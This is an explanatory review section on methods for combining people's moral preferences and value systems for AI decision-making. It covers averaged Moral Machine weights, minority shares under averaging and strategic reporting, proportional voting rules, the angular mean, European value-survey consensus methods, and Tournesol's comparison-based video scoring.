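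The mean discards the spread of people's weights. If half the voters put a weight of +2 on some feature and half put −2, the average is 0, the same as if nobody cared about it. The mean also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, whether or not they care more. Because the model fixes the amount of noise, these people get longer weight vectors, and the formula averages the vectors without rescaling them. The heart study has a similar normalisation problem.

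The fourth step computes the weighted sum for each available outcome, using the average weights, and chooses the highest.

### Why the choice of voting rule drops out

Voting rules often pick different winners, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that most of them agree in their system. They treat the averaged model as an imaginary electorate, in which the share of voters who hold each ranking is the probability the model gives it. The outcome with the highest weighted sum wins, or at least ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for moving up in someone's ranking. These rules include the Borda count, plurality voting (which counts only first choices) and the Copeland rule (which counts head-to-head victories).

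The proof compares rankings in pairs. If outcome a has a higher weighted sum than outcome b, the model makes any ranking that places a above b at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. Every advantage that b gets from one ranking is therefore matched by an equal or greater advantage for a from another, so no rule that meets the three conditions can choose b while rejecting a. The researchers also show that, with this electorate, removing losing options never changes the winner under the Borda count or the Copeland rule, although it can in ordinary elections.

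In the theorem, the choice of voting rule stops mattering only because a single averaged model has replaced the real voters, and the decision to average is more consequential than the choice of rule. In the earlier example with three people, the average weights select C, but a Borda count of the three people's own rankings selects A. An electorate generated from the average weights would choose C under every standard rule, because averaging removes the disagreement that makes the rules diverge.

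### What the tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the system on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew, and checked how often it picked the same winner as a Borda count over the rankings implied by the voters' individual models. With 20 voters, 10 features and five options, the system picked the Borda winner 84.3 per cent of the time when it fitted weights from 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent of the time when it used 100. In a separate test that started from the true weights, averaging them reproduced the Borda winner in up to 93.9 per cent of cases as the number of voters grew. The simulated voters' weights all clustered around a common centre, so neither test included opposing camps.

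On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model matched the Borda winner in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 test cases with two options, and in 95.1 per cent with ten. The Borda count used the fitted models, since nobody knows how all 1.3 million people would have voted on a new case. The test therefore shows that averaging the models gives nearly the same choices as polling them individually, but not that the models are right. Each was fitted to little data. When the researchers raised the number of features in their simulation to 20, accuracy with 30 comparisons fell to 74.6 per cent. The real data had 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per person, so many different sets of weights will usually fit all of a person's answers.

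The researchers acknowledge this problem and point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, so each person's answers help estimate everyone else's weights. They also report better results from a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Many of its few dozen stakeholders answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted about 90 per cent of their choices. However, more answers would not fix the choice of features. The Moral Machine recorded gender and profession, which arguably should not decide who lives, and left out arguably relevant features such as how likely and how severe injuries would be.

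### The minority's share of disputes

Agreement with the Borda count is also a poor test of fairness, because the Borda count can favour majorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how often a minority gets its way when it disagrees with the majority. In their model, everyone in the majority has one weight vector, everyone in the minority has another, and both vectors have length 1.

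Each vector can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a circle. A person prefers outcome x to outcome z if the difference x − z points within 90 degrees of their arrow. Two people whose arrows are φ degrees apart disagree when the difference falls in one of two wedges, each φ degrees wide, which together cover φ/180 of the circle. Feffer and colleagues assume that the differences point in every direction equally often, so groups 90 degrees apart disagree on half of all choices.

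The average arrow lies somewhere between those of the two groups. Whenever it disagrees with the majority, it must agree with the minority, so the minority wins exactly those disputes. Dividing one set of wedges by the other gives

minority's share of disputes = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority)

If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the angle θ between the majority's arrow and the average satisfies

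tan θ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

With a 30 per cent minority 90 degrees away, tan θ is 0.3/0.7 and θ is 23.2 degrees. The minority wins 23.2/90 of the disputes, or about 26 per cent. At 150 degrees, θ falls to 18.8 degrees and the minority wins only 12.5 per cent. The same formula gives these results for other cases:

| Angle between groups | Decisions in dispute | Disputes won by a 10% minority | By a 30% minority | By a 45% minority |
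|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 9.7% | 29.6% | 44.9% |
| 60° | 33% | 8.7% | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| 90° | 50% | 7.0% | 25.8% | 43.7% |
| 120° | 67% | 4.8% | 21.1% | 41.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 36.4% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The minority's share falls because opposing weights cancel. If 70% of people hold one set of weights and 30% hold the exact opposite, the average is 0.4 times the majority's weights. This average ranks outcomes exactly as the majority does, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change which outcome scores highest. Averaging two opposed budgets would still divide the money between the groups, but a crash has only one outcome, so the higher-scoring option is chosen and the other group gets nothing.

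Weights on safety, liberty and nature are usually zero or more, which limits how badly a minority can do, because two such vectors can never be more than 90 degrees apart. Under the model's assumptions, a 30 per cent minority then wins at least 25.8 per cent of disputes. The worst results in the table occur only when some people want the opposite of what others want, which is possible for a feature such as whether the victims are passengers.

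Averaging also has an advantage that a count of disputes leaves out, which is that a minority can win the disputes where it has the most at stake relative to the majority. If the vectors are truthful and share a meaningful scale, a 30 per cent minority wins whenever each of its members would gain more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) what each majority member would lose. Under a majority vote on each case, it would win none of the disputes. As in the heart study, however, pairwise answers don't reveal how much anyone has at stake.

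### Strategic reporting

The share falls further if people misreport their weights. Feffer and colleagues model this as a game in which each group reports any vector of length 1 and wants the average to point as close as possible to its true vector. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of reports in which neither group can do better by changing only its own report.

Suppose the majority's true vector is (1, 0) and the 30 per cent minority's is (0, 1). If both are honest, the average is (0.7, 0.3), and the minority wins 26 per cent of disputes. But the majority can report (0.90, −0.43) instead, claiming to dislike the feature that the minority cares about. The average is then

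0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

which points exactly where the majority wanted. The minority now loses every dispute, and no other report would help it.

The majority can make the average equal its true vector whatever the minority reports, because it has more total weight and can always offset the minority's reports. If the average differed from that vector, the majority could still do better by changing its report, so this would not be an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, therefore, the majority wins every dispute.

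The minority can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is 25.4 degrees for a 30 per cent minority. It reaches this limit by reporting a vector at right angles to the resulting average. In equilibrium, a minority whose true vector is 120 degrees from the majority's therefore understates its opposition by reporting one only 90 degrees away, and the majority still offsets its pull on the average.

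An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180 degrees minus that limit, which is about 155 degrees for a 30 per cent minority and 125 degrees for a 45 per cent one. At larger angles, the groups are so nearly opposed that the minority can approach its goal from either side of the circle. If the majority guards one side, the minority does better by pulling the other way, and the majority then has to move again. The system therefore has no settled result, though this doesn't guarantee the minority anything.

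Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group needn't conspire, as long as each knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. That is a lot to know, and visitors to the Moral Machine answered dilemmas instead of stating weights. They also had little reason to lie, because the website controlled no cars. The analysis is a warning about systems whose users know their answers will have effects. Forbidding negative weights would help in the example above, because the majority already puts all its weight on the first feature and couldn't exaggerate further.

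### Medians and lotteries

In this model, a coordinate-wise median removes an individual's incentive to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The minority gets nothing, as in the budget example from Freeman and colleagues, and Feffer and colleagues suggest this may be worse than averaging. Other robust medians, like those behind Tournesol's ratings, also aim to limit the influence of extreme reports, which is different from giving a minority its share.

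At the other extreme, random dictatorship draws one person at random and uses that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if that person is drawn, and it then decides everything. A 30 per cent minority has a 30 per cent chance of supplying the weights, so in expectation it wins 30 per cent of its disputes with the majority, whatever the angle between the two groups' weights.

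The effect of a lottery depends on how often the draw takes place. A single draw for a whole fleet of cars would let one group decide every dispute, with a 30 per cent chance that it was the minority. A new draw for each crash would bring the groups' shares of the decisions close to 70 and 30 per cent over time, but two identical crashes could end differently by luck alone. Feffer and colleagues cite the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who found such methods unattractive because they leave too much to chance, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who doubted that one person's preferences should settle momentous social decisions. They also mention the objection that people may trust the preferences of their colleagues but not those of a random member of the public. A lottery also does not favour compromises, so if everyone has a different favourite but the same close second choice, the second choice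 never wins.

### Sharing out repeated decisions

A system that makes many decisions can give minorities their share without a lottery by keeping track of who has won before. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) study such rules in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. In each round, every voter approves one or more options and the rule picks one. If the rule always picked the most popular option, a united 51 per cent would win every round.

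One of their rules adapts a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed for parliamentary elections in the 1890s. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the rule divides among the voters who approve the chosen option. The rule picks the option that keeps the largest resulting load as small as possible, so frequent winners find it harder to win again. If seven voters always oppose the other three, a win for the majority adds 1/7 to each of its members' loads, and a win for the minority adds 1/3. The majority wins the first two rounds, bringing its members' loads to 2/7. A third win would raise them to 3/7, which is more than the 1/3 each minority member would carry after a win, so the minority wins round three. The minority wins again in round six and in either round nine or round ten, depending on how the rule breaks a tie, for a total of three wins in ten rounds.

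The Phragmén rule gives a guarantee to any group of voters who share an approved option in every round, even if nobody defined the group in advance. If the group makes up 30 per cent of voters, then in at least 30 per cent of rounds, rounded down, at least one member approves the decision. That member may be a different person each time, so every individual could still do rather badly. Two other rules guarantee that some single member approves that many decisions. The Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter a budget to spend on decisions, requires the number of rounds in advance. Proportional Approval Voting requires everyone's preferences in all the rounds. It gives a voter's first approved decision a value of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then maximises the total over all voters.

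Chandak and colleagues tested these rules on the Moral Machine data. Because individuals had given too few answers, they fitted one model for each of 197 countries. In each of 100 rounds, they counted each model's top-ranked outcome out of 100 as its country's vote. They also trained a combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. It mostly matched simple approval voting rather than blending the countries' views, making the same decision in 84 per cent of rounds. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries and did better for the least satisfied quarter.

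The researchers had selected outcomes on which the countries disagreed, because randomly generated ones led to very similar preferences across countries. Their combined model learned from pooled answers rather than averaging separate vectors, so the experiment tests a system similar to the 2017 one, not the same system. Using one model per country also hides the preferences of any minority within it.

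Fairness over time didn't always lower average satisfaction much. In ballots from US elections in Colorado and California, Proportional Approval Voting distributed satisfaction more equally than picking the most popular option on every issue, with almost the same average. But the basic versions of these rules count decisions and ignore how much each one matters, so a minority might win several trivial decisions and lose the one it cared about. In a crash, the rules would also make a person's survival depend on which group of voters had won the previous cases, which is hard to justify to the victim. Chandak and colleagues say their results don't show that such models are fit to automate moral decisions.

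Strategic voting is also possible. Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule in their setting can be fully strategyproof, because an existing impossibility theorem covers a special case of that setting. However, *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) finds that many rules resist manipulation if voters think only about the current round.

### An average of directions

Rules with a memory have no fixed set of weights that people could inspect in advance. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, show that a single fixed vector can also be proportional over the long run. They replace the ordinary mean with the angular mean, the vector w that minimises

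Σᵢ αᵢ · angle(w, wᵢ)²

where αᵢ is the share of the population with weight vector wᵢ. For two groups, the angular mean lies a fraction α of the way from the majority to the minority. With a 30 per cent minority 150 degrees away, it is 45 degrees from the majority, compared with 18.8 degrees for the ordinary mean. By Feffer and colleagues' formula, the minority then wins exactly 30 per cent of disputes.

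Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, a group with a share α of the population will agree with the angular mean on at least a share α of comparisons. Like Feffer and colleagues, they assume that options vary equally in all directions, but their standard is easier to meet because it also counts comparisons on which everyone agrees. Under the ordinary mean, a 30 per cent minority gets its way in less than 30 per cent of disputes whatever the angle between the groups, yet the mean fails this standard only when the groups are more than about 146 degrees apart.

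In extreme cases, the angular mean achieves proportionality by giving weight to a feature nobody cares about. Suppose 70 per cent of people want to spare passengers, 30 per cent want the exact reverse, and nobody cares about anything else. The angular mean is then 54 degrees from the majority's vector, with a weight of 0.59 on sparing passengers and 0.81 on an irrelevant feature, such as the number of dogs. The minority gets its way in 30 per cent of cases because the irrelevant feature sometimes outweighs the relevant one. This is close to a lottery, except that the same case always gets the same answer.

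Whether any of this matters for the Moral Machine depends on how much people disagree. Baharav and colleagues used 137 weight vectors fitted to its data and found that two of them were on average only 21 degrees apart, and never more than 54. The ordinary and angular means differed by 0.03 degrees. The researchers then kept only the two features that produced the most varied disagreement, which raised the average angle to 80 degrees and the largest to 180. They compared five rules, including the geometric median, which minimises the total distance to everyone's vector, and Proportional Sequential Borda, which ranks options one at a time and reduces the influence of voters who have already had their way. Converting their results into percentages gives the share of comparisons on which the least satisfied voter agrees with the collective ranking:

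| Rule | All features | Two most divisive features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 81% | 0.3% |
| Geometric median | 81% | 0.7% |
| Angular mean | 81% | 1.4% |
| Borda count | 81% | 3.3% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 81% | 22% |

The simple average was therefore about as fair as anything else on the data as collected. The same was roughly true of the 404 people in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. Their vectors were 57 degrees apart on average, but the two means differed by little more than a degree.

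With the divisive features, the angular mean meets its guarantee and the ordinary mean doesn't. But one voter's proportional share among 137 is only 0.7 per cent, so a voter can still lose almost every time even when the guarantee is met. The formal guarantee also treats people as a group only if their weights are identical. In further tests with a few sharply separated clusters of voters, the angular mean stayed well above the guaranteed level as the number of voters grew, while the ordinary mean, the geometric median and the Borda count stayed near or below it.

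Proportional Sequential Borda did far better because it adjusts each ranking to the options at hand. A fixed vector can't do this, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that some rankings are impossible under any single set of weights. If three options lie on a straight line, no weights can put the middle one strictly first, even if it is the compromise most people would accept.

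## European value surveys: one compromise or several

The heart study and the Moral Machine each applied people's weights to one shared description of each outcome. People judging public policies may also disagree about the description. For example, two residents who both care about nature may disagree about whether a wind farm harms it. Researchers working with European surveys have therefore tried to combine people's scores for the outcomes as well as their weights, first into one compromise for everybody and more recently into several, each for a different group.

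### Differences in scores

In the value systems that Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define, everyone considers the same values and alternatives, but each person has their own scores and weights. In the travel example, the four friends score a private car and car sharing from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety, in that order. Applying each friend's weights to that friend's scores gives these utilities:

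| Friend | Weights | Scores, private car | Scores, car sharing | Utility, private car | Utility, car sharing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 7.0 | 1.0 | Private car |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 | Car sharing |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 2.1 | 5.3 | Car sharing |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 1.0 | 7.0 | Car sharing |
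| Total | | | | 13.7 | 17.7 | Car sharing |

Friend 2 gives the private car 6 for power, because people who share a car can't always choose where they go, but only 3 for safety, because he thinks he drives badly. He is used to carpooling, so he rates car sharing higher than the private car on tradition.

The friends disagree mostly because of their scores. Friends 1, 3 and 4 would each make the same choice with any positive weights. Only friend 2's choice depends on his weights, and he would switch to the private car if his weight on power rose above one third. A survey that measured only how much each value matters to them would miss the main source of their disagreement.

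Averaging the scores and weights separately changes the group total. The average weights are (0.35, 0.275, 0.375), and the average scores are (4, 3, 3.5) for the private car and (4, 5, 4) for car sharing. Multiplied together and scaled up to four people, they give 14.15 and 17.1 instead of 13.7 and 17.7. Car sharing still wins, but its lead shrinks from 4 points to 2.95. For each value j, the gap between the two methods is the last term of

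Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · sᵢⱼ = n · w̄ⱼ · s̄ⱼ + Σᵢ (wᵢⱼ − w̄ⱼ)(sᵢⱼ − s̄ⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is person i's own score and s̄ⱼ the average score. The last term is zero if everyone uses the same scores. Here it is largest for safety, because the friend who finds car sharing least safe also cares least about safety.

Averaged scores can also lose their meaning. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025), a set of guidelines for combining value systems, gives the example of two people who both put security first. One thinks widespread gun ownership promotes it, and the other wants strict gun control. A consensus would rank security first and give gun ownership a middling score that neither person accepts. The guidelines recommend combining personal scores only when people differ slightly. If they hold opposite views, the options are to impose a shared definition, leave the value out, or split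 it into two, such as "public security" and "private security".

### The closest consensus

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed the first method for combining whole value systems. It looks for the consensus with the smallest total distance from everyone's numbers. For a single number, such as the weight on one value, the distance is

D(c) = (Σᵢ gᵢ · |tᵢ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p)

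where tᵢ is person i's number, c is the consensus and gᵢ is the influence given to person i. The parameter p, which is at least 1, determines how much large disagreements count. For a full table of scores, the method adds up the terms for all the entries. It runs once for the scores and once for the weights, so it shares the weakness of separate averaging.

Suppose five people divide their weight between safety and liberty, and their weights on safety are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. With equal influence, the three standard cases are:

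| p | Consensus weight on safety | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 (median) | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 (mean) | 1.40 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| ∞ | 0.55 (midpoint of the extremes) | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

At p = 1, raising the consensus slightly above 0.2 would bring it closer to two people and further from three, so the median is best. At p = 2, squaring the distances makes the person at 1 count for more, and the consensus moves to the mean. As p grows without limit, only the largest distance matters, and the best consensus lies halfway between 0.1 and 1. The three people in between could change their weights to anything within that range without affecting that consensus.

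### Are the ends utilitarian and egalitarian?

Lera-Leri and colleagues follow earlier work in calling p = 1 utilitarian, or "maximum utility", and p = ∞ egalitarian, or "maximum fairness". These labels describe how far people are from the consensus, not how well they do under the outcome it selects. Suppose the five people must choose among three outcomes:

| Outcome | Safety | Liberty | Value at p = 1 | Value at p = 2 | Value at p = ∞ | Total of five utilities | Lowest utility |
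|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 26 | 2.8 |
| E | 2 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 22 | 2.0 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 25 | 5.0 |

The "utilitarian" consensus selects E, which has the lowest total utility. The mean selects D, which has the highest, as it always does when everyone shares the same scores. The "egalitarian" consensus also selects D, although D leaves one person with 2.8 and F would give everyone 5. A rule that protected the worst-off person would select F, as would the Nash product, which multiplies people's utilities. The labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" would be accurate only if people cared about having their numbers reflected in the consensus rather than about what happened to them.

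Using p to protect minorities has a similar problem. Abia and colleagues suggest p = ∞ for a city budget in which a few residents need ramps instead of stairs. But p = ∞ favours people with the most extreme weights, and people who need ramps may have ordinary ones. It also rewards exaggeration, since anyone at an extreme can move the midpoint by reporting a more extreme weight.

In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri object to the system's designer choosing p and instead derive it from people's own principles. They used the European Social Survey of 2016, treating countries as agents and agreement that "differences in standards of living should be small" as support for egalitarianism. This gave p = 2.5. In a simulated vote, each country backed the consensus closest to its own value system. Ten countries chose p = 2.5, seven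 chose p = 2.2 (midway between the two extreme solutions), four chose p = 1, and one chose p = 10, which stood in for infinity. One other country chose a method that uses several values of p at once.

Seventeen of the 23 countries therefore preferred something close to the mean. The result is weaker evidence about whether asking for principles helps, because p = 2.2 did nearly as well without using them and beat the principle-based method in seven of eight tests with invented principles. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) balances several values of p instead of choosing one, and reports that earlier attempts to do this heavily favoured p = 1.

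### One consensus for Europe

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their method on data from 34 countries in the European Values Study. Each country's weight on "religiosity" is the share of its respondents who call religion important, and the remaining share is its weight on "permissiveness". Scores from −1 to 1 show how religious and non-religious respondents judge divorce and same-sex parenthood. The weights therefore measure how many people are in each group, not how much anyone cares about either value. The researchers present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not a finding about Europe.

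Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, give results for four values of p, first with equal influence for each country and then with influence in proportion to population. Multiplying their consensus weights by their consensus scores gives the overall judgements in the last two columns:

| p | Weight on religiosity, equal influence | Weight on religiosity, by population | Judgement of same-sex parenthood, equal influence | Judgement of same-sex parenthood, by population |
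|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

When each country's influence depends on its population, the combined European position is approval of same-sex parenthood at p = 1 and disapproval at every higher p shown. Large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain pull the p = 1 result towards approval. At p = ∞, population makes no difference because the formula depends only on the largest disagreement. The resulting weight of 0.58 is the midpoint between Czechia's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94, and no other country affects it.

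Several of these numbers are less definite than they look. Religiosity outweighs permissiveness in 17 of the 34 countries, so if every country has equal influence, any consensus weight on religiosity between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 is equally good at p = 1. The reported 0.504 puts religiosity ahead, but 0.49 would fit the data just as well and put permissiveness ahead.

At p = ∞ the method determines the consensus even less precisely. The 2022 paper gives non-religious people's consensus score for divorce as 0.234 and the 2024 paper gives 0.159, and both are optimal. Countries disagree most about same-sex parenthood, which non-religious people score from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, so the largest distance between a country's score and the consensus can't be less than 0.775. Any consensus score for divorce between about 0 and 0.32 keeps every country's divorce score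 within that distance.

Separate averaging made little difference here. At p = 2 with equal influence, it gives a judgement of −0.135 on same-sex parenthood, compared with −0.128 from averaging the countries' own overall judgements. A bigger weakness is that the average describes few countries well. The weight on religiosity averages 0.71 in the 17 more religious countries and 0.35 in the others, and only three countries are within 0.05 of the overall mean.

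The 2024 paper also applies the method to a consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Participants divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices. From these answers, researchers inferred each person's ranking of five values and a table with a 1 wherever a value was relevant to a policy and a 0 elsewhere. The most common link, between leadership and the policy of letting the municipality take charge, appeared in 45.2 per cent of the 795 people's tables.

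At both ends of the scale, every policy gets the same score whatever the weights, so neither end can be used to choose among the policies. At p = 1, the consensus table is all zeros because no link has majority support. At p = ∞, every entry is 0.5 and all five values tie. The mean keeps the percentages and still gives the policies different scores.

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with p before choosing one, and to weigh the gain for the most distant person against the loss for everyone else. In the energy rankings, moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ cut the largest distance from three places to two and raised the average distance by 8 per cent. In the relevance tables, the same change halved the largest distance but raised the average sevenfold. The value of p at which the consensus is equally far from the p = 1 and p = ∞ results was about 3 in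 the energy data and between 2 and 3 in the European data, so no single p represents the same ethical compromise in every dataset.

### Several agreements

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues drop the requirement of a single consensus. In their method, each person states how far they are willing to concede, with one limit for scores and another for weights. The algorithm links two people if their scores and weights are both within the stricter person's limits. Each person then moves a little towards the people they are linked to and a little back towards their own original position. The algorithm rechecks the distances after every round, dropping some links and adding others. The steps back shrink over time, so people who remain connected end up with the same value system.

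The cost of conceding depends on how much a person cares about a value. If a person's own score is sᵢ and their weight on the value is wᵢ, accepting a group score of s costs

((s − sᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ))²

The people who care most about a value have the most say over what satisfies it. In the travel example, friend 2 has a weight of 0.6 on safety, so changing a safety score by one point gives him a penalty of 6.25. The same change gives friend 3, whose weight is 0.3, a penalty of only 2.04. Each group minimises its members' total penalty, so its score is a weighted mean of theirs. If all four friends formed one group, the private car would get about 3.1 for safety instead of the plain average of 3.5.

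People can end up moving further than their limits, despite what the description suggests, because the algorithm compares their current positions with one another and not with where they started. Suppose five people with equal weights give scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and none wants to move more than 1.5. Each is within 1.5 of a neighbour, so all five are connected and converge on 2. The people who started at 0 and 4 have then moved by 2, which is more than their limit of 1.5.

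The tests used survey data without asking anyone how far they would concede. The researchers gave everyone the same limits, based on the distances between pairs of people or countries:

| Data | Limit at the first quartile of distances | At the median | At the third quartile | At the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch energy policy, 876 people | 45 groups | 8 groups | 3 groups | 1 group |
| European Values Study, 36 countries | 11 groups | 2 groups | 1 group | Not run |

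Tighter limits brought people closer to their group's value system, and the paper reports a substantial improvement in individual utilities over a single consensus. But "utility" here means closeness to one's own value system, not the benefit from a policy. Smaller groups will almost always score better on this measure, and a person alone in a group scores perfectly. The comparison therefore shows how far a single consensus departs from people's own value systems, but not whether several agreements lead to better decisions. On the energy tables, the single consensus at p = ∞ had the advantage of a very narrow range of utilities, although most people did better in the groups.

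At the median limit, the European countries form two recognisable groups. One leans religious and consists mainly of Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal. The other leans permissive and is mostly Western European. Religious respondents' consensus score for same-sex parenthood is −0.62 in one group and 0.11 in the other. The paper assigns the higher scores to the religious group, but this is probably a labelling error. In the 2022 country data, religious respondents score same-sex parenthood negatively in 16 of the 17 countries with religious majorities.

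For the energy policies, the researchers preferred eight groups, which fitted people nearly as well as 45. They ranked the policies for each group with TOPSIS, a standard method that compares each option with an ideal best and an ideal worst. Each of the six policies came first or tied for first in at least one group. Becoming an energy supplier for the whole Netherlands ranked first for two groups and last for another. The grouping shows the municipality more clearly how people disagree, but it does not determine which policy to choose.

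### Staying close to people's decisions

Abia and colleagues argue that closeness should apply to decisions, not just to the numbers behind them. Their principle of "minimal decision divergence" says that a group's value system should lead to choices as close as possible to those its members would make. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their limits on concessions put this principle into practice, but a small change in weights can affect a decision more than a large one. For example, moving 0.15 of friend 2's weight from safety to power would reverse his choice, while friend 1 would choose the private car under any weights.

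Applying the principle directly requires a measure of how much two decisions differ. One measure is the number of people whose first choice is overridden. In the example with outcomes D, E and F, three of the five people would choose E and two would choose D, so E overrides the fewest first choices. F does badly because it is nobody's first choice, although it is everyone's second. Using this measure amounts to holding a plurality vote, with the same disadvantages for minorities. Another measure is the total utility people lose compared with their own first choices. This measure favours D, because the outcome with the largest total utility always has the smallest total loss.

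The guidelines leave the choice of measure open and allow extra weight for large individual disagreements. According to the guidelines, the calculation grows with the number of possible decisions, so the principle suits a short list of policies better than an AI system that faces a huge range of situations. Their suggestion for larger problems is to test a sample of decisions, which gives only an approximate answer.

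### When only one action is possible

Having several agreements is most useful when different people can have different outcomes. If friend 1 drives alone and the others share a car, everyone gets their first choice and the total utility rises from 17.7 to 23.7. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas, provided people with similar values live near one another. An AI system can adapt to each group more easily. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate pattern of behaviour for each group of users.

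Someone must still decide how many groups to have. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, assume that people broadly agree on scores and differ in their weights, and they define two measures for this choice. Representativeness is the average share of a person's stated preferences that their group's weights reproduce. Conciseness is the rate of disagreement between the two most similar groups, so it falls when two groups would make nearly the same choices. The 2026 paper combines them into one number to minimise:

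(1 − representativeness) / conciseness

For example, groups that reproduce 90 per cent of preferences and disagree with each other at least 40 per cent of the time score 0.25. Adding groups might raise the share of preferences reproduced to 95 per cent but lower the minimum disagreement to 10 per cent, giving a worse score of 0.5. The formula penalises needless groups, but it doesn't measure whether a society can carry out more than one decision.

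A single tax rate or national law has to apply to every group. Abia and colleagues point to structured discussion as one way to reach a decision, since people may discover shared concerns or agree on what a value means. They note that discussion takes time, that its results may depend on who takes part, and that groups can suppress dissent or become more extreme. Groups can use discussion instead of a calculation or before one.

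Lera-Leri and colleagues propose, as future work, finding a consensus for each community and then combining the communities. The effect depends on how the second step weights the communities. If each community's consensus is a plain mean and the second step weights communities by size, the result equals the mean of the whole population. If all communities count equally, people in small ones gain influence. In the energy data, many of the 45 groups contained only one person, who would then have as much influence as the entire largest group.

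## Tournesol: limiting the pull of extreme scores

One person can also gain a lot of influence because few others have scored the same thing. This happens often on Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to say which ones algorithms should recommend more widely. There are far more videos than volunteers, so a few people, or one person with an agenda, may decide a video's score. Tournesol's developers have therefore worked on rules that limit how far any single rater can move a result. The rules combine value scores, not value weights, but the same arithmetic could limit one person's effect on an average weight.

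According to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Tournesol grew out of worries about recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns. Lê-Nguyên Hoang, a science YouTuber and a scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, built the platform with friends in their spare time. They set up the nonprofit Tournesol Association in April 2021. Tournesol still maintains a browser extension that shows its recommendations on the YouTube home page, and updated it in May 2026. Mozilla's download page lists 1,968 users for the Firefox version, so the project remains tiny compared with YouTube.

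### From comparisons to individual scores

In *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), a contributor picks two videos and compares them with a slider, from 0 if the left video is far better to 100 if the right one is. The paper lists ten criteria for these comparisons, but only whether a video "should be largely recommended" appears by default. The other nine include being reliable and not misleading, encouraging better habits, and being entertaining. Someone who answers only the default question weighs these values privately, and the platform records only the result.

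Hoang and colleagues chose comparisons over ratings because people use rating scales differently. If very rigorous viewers rate a mathematics video and easygoing viewers rate a cookery video, the mathematics video may score lower on reliability even though it is more reliable. Ratings also bunch at the top of the scale, making it hard to tell good videos from excellent ones.

The next step turns each contributor's comparisons into a personal score for every video they have compared. Tournesol uses a generalised form of the Bradley–Terry model, the method that the kidney exchange study used to score patient profiles. The original model handles only choices between two options, while the general form also handles slider positions. If θ_b and θ_c are a person's scores for videos b and c, the probability of a comparison r in favour of b is

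p(r) ∝ f(r) · exp(r · (θ_b − θ_c))

where f describes how the person's answers would spread out if the two videos were equally good. Suppose r runs from −1 to 1 and f is the same everywhere in that range. A score gap of 1 then leads to an average slider position about 66 per cent of the way towards the better video. A gap of 3 leads to 84 per cent and a gap of 5 to 90 per cent. The algorithm looks for the scores that best explain all of a person's comparisons, with a mild pull towards zero that keeps scores moderate when there are few comparisons.

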